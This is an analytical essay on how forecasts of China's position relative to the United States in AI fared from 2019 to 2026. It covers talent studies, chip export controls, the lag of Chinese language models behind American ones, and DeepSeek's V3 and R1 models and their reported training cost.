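MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) studied researchers with papers accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, whom it considered roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. American institutions employed nearly 60% of them and Chinese institutions about 11%. More of these researchers had earned their first degrees in China than in any other country, but 56% of that group were in the United States and only 34% in China. Among those who had finished graduate study in the United States, 88% had stayed there.

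This was strong evidence that the United States had more top researchers, but MacroPolo noted that the lead depended on immigration. If every researcher from China had gone home, the American lead over China would have shrunk by two-thirds.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study with papers from the 2022 conference. The table combines its results with figures from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

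| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% |

MacroPolo's 2023 summary does not give the share of Chinese graduates who worked in China, but we can estimate it from the table. If nearly everyone at Chinese institutions had studied in China, those institutions employed about 60% of China's graduates in 2022. The same calculation for 2019 gives 38%, close to the 37% that Sheehan and Zhuang report. Chinese institutions therefore probably employed most of China's top graduates by 2022, two years after MacroPolo had reported that most were in the United States.

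The change did not come mainly from people leaving American jobs. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The few who returned could still have a large effect. One of them, Yang Zhilin, helped found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

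DeepSeek gave the clearest sign that a Chinese company could build a strong model mainly with people trained at home. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. The study came from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The researchers found affiliations for 201 people:

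- 111 of them (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions.
- 49 (24%) had been at an American institution at some point, and 31 of those had spent just one year there.
- 15 (7%) had a current American affiliation.

These figures are approximate. Zegart and Johnston took them from OpenAlex, a catalog of academic papers that can confuse people with the same name. It lists some DeepSeek engineers as currently affiliated with a children's hospital in Boston or a drug company, which is unlikely. Mistakes like these tend to add foreign jobs to a person's record, so the share who never left China may be higher than 55%. But the catalog can also miss study abroad that did not lead to a paper.

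The results changed little as the company grew. In a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, 145 of 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

Zegart and Johnston also argued that the United States was failing to keep the researchers it trained. A study of DeepSeek's authors is poor evidence for that, because it mostly leaves out people who stayed in America, who were unlikely to work for a company in Hangzhou. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and found that nearly all of them stayed.

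Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. So about half of the total fall happened in that one year, long after MacroPolo's first study. Rogelberg (2026) pointed out in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* that more researchers were still arriving than leaving. The fall is weak evidence about Chinese researchers, because the company behind Stanford HAI's count of AI talent does not track people inside China.

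MacroPolo was right about 2019, but its figures went out of date quickly. Anyone who still cited them in 2023 as evidence that China could not keep its best researchers was wrong.

### Foreign chips and software

In DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019), Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner argued that Chinese AI depended on American technology at two levels, the first of which was software. Most developers build models with a framework, a set of ready-made program parts that saves them from writing out all the mathematics. The dominant frameworks were Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Baidu's alternative had between a tenth and a third as much activity as they did.

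The second was chips. Chinese companies had designed chips for running finished models but trained the models on GPUs, mainly from Nvidia. SenseTime's computing center alone used 14,000 GPUs. Some of China's most promising chip startups also built their products on American designs. Ding had been equally doubtful in 2018, writing that catching up in hardware could take a long time, "if it happens at all."

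The argument about chips has held up best. American companies still owned most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese chips still performed well below Nvidia's. In July 2025, MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, listed limited access to advanced chips among the weaknesses of Chinese AI, though it found China closing in on the United States in models. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that America's most significant advantage was in compute, not in models.

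China also depended on American software, but this did much less harm. The American frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch are open source, so anyone can copy and change them. The US government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than it can take back code that Chinese developers have already downloaded. Laskai and Toner had themselves called it an open question whether China needed its own frameworks to lead in AI.

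Laskai and Toner also thought that if the United States closed off its AI technology, Chinese developers would have a reason to build their own, however difficult or expensive that was. Earlier campaigns to replace Windows and Intel processors had produced no strong competitor, partly because Chinese companies could buy the American products. Chinese chipmakers did gain a large share of their home market after the export controls of 2022 and 2023, and ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) credits the controls with spurring China's own industry. The controls probably helped, but Huawei had announced its first chip for training AI in 2019, so the effort began before the broad controls.

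### Political control and invention

Frey and Osborne made the most ambitious case against a Chinese lead. They believed that AI needed another breakthrough because existing programs learned too inefficiently. AlphaGo, for example, had played many millions of games against itself before it beat Lee Sedol, far more than any human player needs. They thought the lead would go to whichever country first built programs that could learn from less data.

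Some analysts expected the United States to stay ahead of China in AI because they thought breakthroughs come from people who exchange ideas freely, try many things and challenge accepted opinions. They argued that China's censorship and political pressure on companies discourage all of this. They accepted that a strong state can help a country catch up by copying, as it had in the Soviet Union, Japan and South Korea, but none of those countries had overtaken the United States, although many experts in the 1980s had expected Japan to do so in computers.

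Frey and Osborne's expectation that the United States would stay ahead was still correct in 2026 for the best released models, but their reasoning was partly wrong. In May 2020, three weeks before their essay appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model trained on an enormous amount of text. Over the next few years, developers made rapid progress by using more data and compute, not through the advance Frey and Osborne had predicted. They had expected this approach to bring diminishing returns.

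It is difficult to say how much political control held China back, because American companies also had more money, more chips and more of the top researchers, any of which could explain why they built the first powerful language models. Political control clearly did not prevent every important invention in China. Researchers in Beijing developed residual networks in 2015, although they worked for Microsoft. In 2024 DeepSeek published a way to train models by trial and error with less computing power, and developers in other countries adopted it.

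A milder version of the argument has more support. *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, from Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese commentary, includes an essay that accepts that the United States leads in general-purpose models and chip design. The essay advises China to focus on developing and selling applications instead of seeking original breakthroughs. This fits Frey and Osborne's comparison with Japan, in which a country good at catching up comes close to the leader without passing it.

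Frey has since applied the argument to the United States as well. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he warned that concentrating power in a few large technology companies could hold back innovation, as centralized government control could in China.

### What the skeptics missed

The skeptics were right that the United States was ahead when they wrote. Few of them made a dated forecast, so it would be unfair to say they all misjudged the speed of change. Castro and McLaughlin expected China to catch up, MacroPolo warned that the American lead in talent could shrink, and Laskai and Toner said that restrictions might push China to build its own technology. But readers who concluded from these studies that China would remain far behind were mistaken. In May 2023 the best American model scored more than 1,300 on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers,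 and the best Chinese model scored below 1,000, Rogelberg reports. By March 2026 the difference was 39 points.

The skeptics' own work contained some evidence of rapid change. A table in Ding's report shows that China's share of presentations at a leading AI conference rose from 12% in 2010 to 20.5% in 2015. His index used only the 2015 figure, so it did not measure how quickly China was improving. He suggested calculating the index for earlier years to project trends, which would have addressed this problem.

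The skeptics also underestimated how far a country could get by following others. Ding observed in 2018 that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce the world's most advanced algorithms, but he treated this mainly as a sign that they lacked original ideas. That ability turned out to be one of China's greatest strengths. A shortage of chips slowed Chinese developers, but their models did not fall as far behind as one might expect from their share of the world's compute.

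By 2024 ITIF had become much less skeptical. It described China as advancing rapidly in AI research and applications and thought American efforts to hold it back were unlikely to succeed. Toner and Ding remained doubtful about China's position and wrote a joint article with Jenny Xiao in 2023. In a separate essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding shifted attention from inventing AI to using it across the economy. He argued that China had been slow to adopt earlier information technologies and lacked enough skilled workers to spread AI widely. This challenged Lee's belief that putting AI to use was China's great strength. The narrowing gap in test scores does not settle Ding's later argument, because a country could have models almost as good as America's and still gain less from them.

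## 2022–2024: the view after ChatGPT that China was years behind

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a more capable model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. Soon afterwards, many observers put China two or three years behind the United States. Two years earlier, Schmidt and Work had called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications.

Observers now judged Chinese AI by its language models, whereas earlier judgments had rested on face recognition, phone apps, startup funding and research papers. Chinese AI had not become worse, but American companies had led in language models since at least May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. Few people outside the field had used a language model before ChatGPT, so the American lead came as a surprise. According to CSET's *Will China Overtake the U.S. on AI*, Helen Toner, by then at CSET, told The Washington Post that China's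 government had opened its huge collections of face data to companies, while companies in democratic countries had invested less in surveillance.

The first Chinese answer to ChatGPT made the gap look large. Baidu launched its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on March 16, 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out, and showed only prerecorded examples at the event. Users who later got access gave it mediocre reviews because it struggled with basic math and translation. *The Sino-American tech race*, a magazine article written when GPT-4 was new, described ERNIE as "widely seen as less clever" than ChatGPT and reported that "those in the know" estimated the gap at two or three years.

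A recorded launch does not prove that a model is bad, since a Chinese company takes a political risk whenever its chatbot answers live. Most people also could not test Chinese chatbots themselves until August 2023, when the government approved the first eight for public release, including ERNIE Bot, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Before then, opinions of these chatbots came from demonstrations and a limited group of users.

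### "Years, not months"

The fullest case for the new view was *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. Toner wrote it with Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, and Jeffrey Ding, by then a professor at George Washington University. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned the Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China move faster. The three replied that China was too far behind for this to be a good reason not to regulate. They compared the fear of Chinese AI to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials greatly overestimated Soviet forces.

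They estimated that Chinese language models were "at least two or three years behind" the best American ones, and perhaps more. The estimate came from Chinese AI researchers they had spoken to. They did not say how many researchers they had asked or how those researchers measured the gap.

Two of the three, Ding and Xiao, had just published a much more detailed study, *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), which examined 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. They chose the most significant models by size and training compute, recorded who built and funded each, and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. The sample was uneven, since it included image generators as well as language models, and one entry needed only a few minutes of training on a single GPU.

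Their conclusion was milder than the article's. They wrote that top Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western models in performance, and they gave two kinds of evidence.

Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters, more than the 175 billion in GPT-3, which came out 11 months earlier. But a bigger model is better only if its developers also train it on enough data, as the London company DeepMind showed in 2022 with a fairly small model called Chinchilla. Some of the highest Chinese parameter counts also came from models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time.

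The other was benchmark results. An English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a test of reading and reasoning. This was an achievement, but developers could do well on SuperGLUE by training a model specifically for its tasks, and GPT-3 scored far below the record. A high score was therefore weak evidence that a model could respond sensibly to almost any request, as ChatGPT did.

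Ding and Xiao knew that such comparisons could be misleading. Their main example was WuDao 2.0, which the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in 2021. It was a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks, but news reports presented it as a single model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The academy published no paper clearly describing the whole system, and some of the models' test results may have depended on how the researchers worded the questions.

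In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), an interview published the same month as the Foreign Affairs article, Ding said Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 on various benchmarks about one and a half to two years after its release. Within three months, an overlapping group of people had given three estimates: "not far behind", "one and a half to two years" and "at least two or three years". Most readers of Foreign Affairs saw only the last, which was the largest. The estimates are partly about different things, because the interview figure concerns a model from 2020 and the article's concerns the best American models of 2023.

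### Chips

The export controls of October 2022 made the article's argument about chips much stronger. They covered chipmaking equipment and Nvidia's best chips for training language models, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other chips more slowly, and sold those to China until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023. Chinese companies could still legally rent the restricted chips from American cloud providers, as Toner and colleagues pointed out. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) call the October 2022 controls and the release of ChatGPT a month later "dual shocks" for Chinese developers.

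The controls cannot have caused the lag in the survey, because 22 of the 26 models came out before October 2022. But some Chinese developers were already short of compute. The table gives Ding and Xiao's figures for how much several of them used. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of calculations a machine does in a day at a quadrillion per second.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
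|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3,650 |
| PLUG | Alibaba | April 2021 | 427 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 796 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 4,095 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 3,634 |

PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3, but Huawei stopped training it after using less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Alibaba had planned to train PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35. With Yuan 1.0, a Chinese company matched GPT-3's compute within a year and a half of its release. The compute figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is less certain because the survey gives a number about one-seventh as large elsewhere.

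By the time Chinese developers had matched the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took nearly 70 times as much. Anyone who assumed that a Chinese company would need the same amount of compute to match GPT-4 had good reason to expect that it would take a long time.

The shortage of chips was a poor guide to how long China would take to match an existing model. DeepSeek's V2 equaled GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in May 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B nearly matched it a month later. V2 took an estimated one-twentieth of GPT-4's compute, and Qwen2-72B about one-seventh. Developers everywhere had learned to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek trained V2 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first U.S. export controls.

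### Dependence on foreign research

Toner and colleagues also argued that Chinese developers mostly reproduced and adjusted work published abroad. They compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would lose speed if the leaders did. They also cited a 2022 case in which a Google researcher found that a long survey paper from the Beijing Academy, with nearly 100 authors, had copied passages from other papers.

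This was a good reason to doubt that China would take the lead, but a weak reason to expect a lag of several years, because a follower that builds on the leader's work is usually close behind.

Ding argued more specifically that the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to improve it. He had not seen a Chinese paper that applied this method to a large language model. OpenAI had published the general idea, but Ding suspected that making it work took practical knowledge that no paper contained. He added that he might have missed something, since the survey ended in 2022. Chinese developers acquired the practical knowledge quickly, and by early 2024 DeepSeek had published its method for training models by trial and error with less computing power.

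Ding also said that Chinese companies lacked access to the open-source techniques that help a technology spread. This was already partly out of date. His survey included GLM-130B, an open-source language model that Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu had released in August 2022, although users had to apply for access and explain their intended use. The Chinese startup Baichuan released an open-weight model in the same month as the interview.

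### Censorship

A language model can produce text on any subject, which is a problem for Chinese companies because the government punishes them for text it prohibits. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Journalists found that ERNIE Bot gave canned answers about the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and refused to answer other political questions.

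China's rules were demanding too. Regulations from January 2023 required companies to "dispel rumors" spread with their AI tools. Draft rules from April would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which is close to impossible with data from the web.

Toner and colleagues thought that this approach could seriously hold back Chinese companies. Ding expected the government to soften the draft, and it did. The final rules took effect in August 2023 and asked companies to take measures to improve accuracy rather than guarantee it. They also exempted research on models not yet offered to the public. According to MERICS, the number of approved models later reached 117.

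Censorship delayed Chinese chatbots more than it delayed the models behind them. It still made the chatbots worse on political subjects, but benchmarks of math, programming and general knowledge include few political questions.

### When Chinese models matched GPT-3 and GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check on the estimates for the later models, though Epoch AI did not calculate the scores until after 2023. Two models count as equal on the index if their scores are within one point. The index has no score for GPT-3, so the first two rows of the table rely on compute and on Ding's account.

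| American model | First Chinese match | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Yuan 1.0 (October 2021) | Training compute | 16 months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Late 2021 to mid-2022 | Benchmarks, according to Ding | 18–24 months |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | Yi-34B (November 2023) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 11 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 months |

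GPT-3.5 is the model that ran the first version of ChatGPT. Yi-34B came from 01.AI, a startup that Kai-Fu Lee had founded in 2023.

The GPT-3 dates are the least certain, because the developers themselves reported most results from that time. Someone who counts only models that outsiders could obtain and test might choose GLM-130B, which would make the lag about 26 months.

DeepSeek-V2 matched the original GPT-4 under the one-point rule in May 2024, a lag of 14 months, with a score of 125.5 against GPT-4's 125.8. The first Chinese model in Epoch AI's data to score clearly higher than GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, in September 2024, a lag of 18 months. The match could also have come before May, since the data includes no score for Qwen1.5-72B, released in February. The margin of error on each score is several points wide, but none of these dates gives a lag of two years. The 14-month lag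 is the longest Epoch AI has found since 2023, and twice the average.

Toner and colleagues were right that China was behind in June 2023, but China needed less time to catch up than the figure they gave. Chinese models equaled GPT-3.5 five months after the article appeared and GPT-4 six months after that.

The researchers they spoke to may instead have used "three years behind" to mean that the best Chinese models of June 2023 were roughly as good as GPT-3, an American model that was then three years old. That could have been accurate. The phrase is misleading if readers take it to mean that China needed three more years to reach the American level of June 2023, because followers know what works and can move faster than the leaders did.

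The article's forecast that China did not "appear poised to surge ahead" has held up. Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Toner and colleagues did not predict that the lag would stay at two or three years, and they allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". They also warned that Chinese progress would probably slow if innovation slowed elsewhere, but innovation elsewhere did not slow, so this remains untested.

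Many readers drew the stronger conclusion that China would remain years behind. American Affairs later argued that Americans had become complacent "against available evidence", believing that China lacked the chips for a breakthrough or could only copy. That is a fair criticism of the general mood but less so of the article.

### What the doubters could see

Well before 2025, some people rejected the view that China was far behind. In May 2023 the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called the American position "relatively precarious". *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, a background paper from NBR, an American research institute that studies Asia, described a "vibrant" field in China, with far more developers of language models than any country except the United States, Canada and France. But having many developers does not show that any of them is good, and Wang's warning was more about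 the pace of the race than about the quality of particular Chinese models.

The best evidence came from testing the models directly. Most of the leading Chinese models were open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power could run them rather than rely on the developers' claims. The most useful comparison was with the American company Meta, which also released its Llama models with open weights. The table uses Epoch AI's scores.

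| Date | Chinese open-weight model | Score | Meta's best at the time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Yi-34B (01.AI) | 117.3 | Llama 2-70B | 113.5 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 125.5 | Llama 3-70B | 119.3 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 129.3 | Llama 3.1-405B | 127.8 |

Yi-34B had about half as many parameters as Meta's model, and Qwen2.5-72B had less than a fifth as many. The table shows that by late 2023 Chinese models were at least close to those of Meta, one of the richest American developers. It does not prove that the Chinese models were better, because the differences in score are within the margins of error.

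This comparison was still only partial, because the best American models were closed and Meta's usually trailed them. People who looked only at open-weight models in 2024 could have thought that China had already caught up, but it was also possible to miss how good Chinese models had become by looking only at ChatGPT.

### Schmidt changes his mind

Eric Schmidt told a Harvard audience in October 2023 that the United States was ahead of China (The Harvard Crimson). On May 7, 2024, he told Bloomberg TV that the American lead was "two or three years probably", which he called "an eternity" in his world (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). He said that China was struggling with a chip shortage but was ready to win if it could get them. He also expected the lead to "continue for a while", according to a longer excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*.

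Epoch AI dates DeepSeek's release of V2 to the same day. Schmidt could hardly have known how good V2 was, but his figure was already too high. It was also close to the two years he had suggested in 2021, although Chinese developers had since gone from imitating GPT-3 to matching GPT-4.

Late in 2024, Schmidt retracted this claim in another Bloomberg interview. He said a meeting had convinced him that China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He said that new Chinese models rivaled the best American ones, which he "never thought would be possible", and that China had caught up or was very close. He named two models, Alibaba's Qwen and one transcribed as "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan. In December he said that China had caught up over the previous six months despite American efforts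 to keep advanced chips from it, Quartz reported. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* quotes him as calling the way China had done so "remarkable".

Schmidt was right to change his mind, and he did it before DeepSeek's R1 persuaded most other people, but he went too far. His description of China's lag went from an eternity to almost nothing, when the lag had shrunk by perhaps half between the spring and mid-November 2024. At that point the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5-72B, was three points behind Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had announced in February and released more widely in May. That put China six to nine months behind. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September, scored higher than Gemini.

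Others still held the older view. *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI*, published in The Diplomat in December 2024, cited the Chinese military's use of Meta's Llama instead of a Chinese model as a sign that China saw itself as far behind. This is weak evidence, since a military research team might choose Llama simply because it is free and familiar. The article also pointed out that Chinese-language users of Chatbot Arena (now Arena) preferred Google's and OpenAI's models to 01.AI's. This was better evidence that American models were ahead, but users' preferences could not show whether the lead was months or years.

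## 2025: DeepSeek and the claim that the gap had closed

In late January 2025 a chatbot app from DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store. R1, the model behind it, matched OpenAI's o1 on several difficult tests, and news reports put its cost at less than $6 million. Schmidt had said in late 2024 that China had caught up or nearly so, and after R1 many other people, including investors, came to agree.

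### What was new in V3 and R1

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which is built on V3 with further training in solving problems step by step. R1 writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek released both models with open weights.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of the parameters are in separate blocks called experts. For each token, a router picks eight of 256 experts, and the others are not used (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). This lets a very large model train and run on much less compute than its size suggests.

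The basic design was several years old. Google had used it for translation in 2020, the French company Mistral used it in a language model in January 2024, and DeepSeek had used its own version in V2. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that V3 was not a sudden breakthrough. The advances in V3 were mostly in engineering. DeepSeek's engineers found a better way to spread work evenly among the experts. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and by their account were the first to show that this works for an extremely large model. They also arranged the training so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them, which was especially useful on the H800 because its connections to other chips were slower.

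R1's main novelty was its training, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by training V3's base model on problems in math, programming and logic. The model produced 16 answers to each problem, and a program scored each answer for correctness and for following the required format. The researchers subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores varied. Training then made the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. This method saves a lot of compute because, unlike an older one, it doesn't need a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer will do.

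DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for high school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew longer as it began to recheck its work. But the answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then about 800,000 more training examples and a second round of trial-and-error training.

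OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that this kind of training worked but kept the details secret. DeepSeek published a method that other developers could follow.

### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek's paper gives scores for both models on ten benchmarks. The scores are percentages, except on Codeforces, where they are the share of human competitors each model beat.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
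|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Math problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
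| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | Understanding long passages | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 each came first on five benchmarks. R1 never led by more than 2.5 points, while o1 led by eight points on code editing and 17 on questions about little-known facts. The two were level in math and contest programming, where a program can check the answers and DeepSeek's training method works best.

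DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. The two models may therefore have been tested under different conditions. DeepSeek also acknowledged that its training data might contain reworded versions of older test questions. But people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them gave a similar result. On January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in Chatbot Arena rankings adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

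### What the $5.6 million covered

The famous cost figure comes from the V3 report. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The last row comes from a later version of the R1 paper.

| Training | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
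| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3, total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| Additional training for R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The number of hours is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports, each H800 would have had to do about 340 trillion calculations a second. That is roughly a third of its maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, which is typical for a large training run. But outsiders cannot confirm the number of tokens.

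The figure leaves out most of what it costs to develop a model. The V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the calculation also omits salaries, data and the cost of buying the chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. He said he could not be certain the reports were true. At the same price per chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million, about seven times the published figure.

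News reports often used the number in invalid comparisons. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, wrote that DeepSeek's new model had cost 3% to 5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent developing o1. That percentage compared the cost of one V3 training run with an estimate for o1's entire development.

### The reaction in January

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Shares in electricity companies also fell, because investors had expected them to supply new data centers. Constellation Energy was down 20% by mid-afternoon.

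The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's success "AI's Sputnik moment", the comparison Kai-Fu Lee had used for AlphaGo's effect on China. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the success a "wake-up call", a phrase he credited to President Trump.

The fall in share prices was poor evidence about which country led. Investors mainly feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Amodei called the fall "baffling" because AI companies usually spend savings from efficiency on training better models. He was right about demand, since the largest American technology companies later planned much higher spending for 2026. The stock analyst Dan Ives told clients on the day of the crash that launching a chatbot was much easier than building AI infrastructure.

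The timing of the panic was also odd, because DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn attention then. He suspected that R1 became famous partly because users could see its reasoning, which they could not do with o1.

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security firm Recorded Future, suggested that the Cold War "missile gap" was a better comparison than Sputnik. Toner and colleagues had already made the missile gap comparison in 2023. It fits 2025 less well, because anyone could download R1 and test it instead of guessing how capable it was.

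### How many months behind

The case that the gap had closed was strong. DeepSeek had matched the best released American model in math and programming despite using slower chips, and had then given its model away. City Journal's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025) concluded that there were few technical barriers to competing at the frontier, and reported that most experts its author spoke with thought China was behind by "at most six to nine months—if at all".

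Sacks gave a different figure on January 28, saying the American lead was three to six months. He said R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier. City Journal put the delay between o1 and R1 at one month because it used a later date for o1.

| Model | First published scores | Release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | September 12, 2024 | December 5, 2024 |
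| o3 (OpenAI) | December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 20, 2025 | January 20, 2025 |

DeepSeek released R1 six and a half weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1. But OpenAI had already published that version's scores in September, when it released only the weaker preview, and R1 came out just over four months after that.

The best argument against the claim that the gap had closed is o3, which OpenAI announced a month before R1 appeared. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, far above R1's 71.5% and 49.2%. Outsiders could not use o3 until April, so the claim was nearly true of released models when R1 came out, but it was false of the best models the two countries were known to have built.

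In May 2025, Recorded Future agreed with Sacks that the lag was three to six months, based on benchmarks, expert opinion and Elo scores, which are ratings from head-to-head comparisons. It expected China to remain a close second until 2030, though Chinese models might sometimes lead. Sacks repeated his estimate in June, qualifying it with a "maybe", according to Alper's Reuters article *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025). The White House then clarified that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. Sacks had a reason to favor a low estimate, because he was using the short lag to argue against regulating American companies.

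Sacks also said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If so, the short lag would partly reflect copying. In its paper, DeepSeek denied deliberately adding answers from OpenAI's models during the last phase of V3's main training, but acknowledged that many of the web pages it collected contained such answers. Copying cannot fully account for R1-Zero, which improved by being rewarded for correct answers, though the V3 base model it was built on may have picked up some reasoning patterns from those pages.

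### Amodei's argument about cost

Amodei argued that V3 was about what one should expect from a good laboratory at the end of 2024. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and reasoned as follows:

1. Sonnet's training took place seven to ten months before V3's, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much.
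2. V3 was not as good as Sonnet. On Amodei's rough estimate, a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much as one of Sonnet's.
3. V3 could therefore have cost about one-eighth as much as Sonnet without beating the trend.

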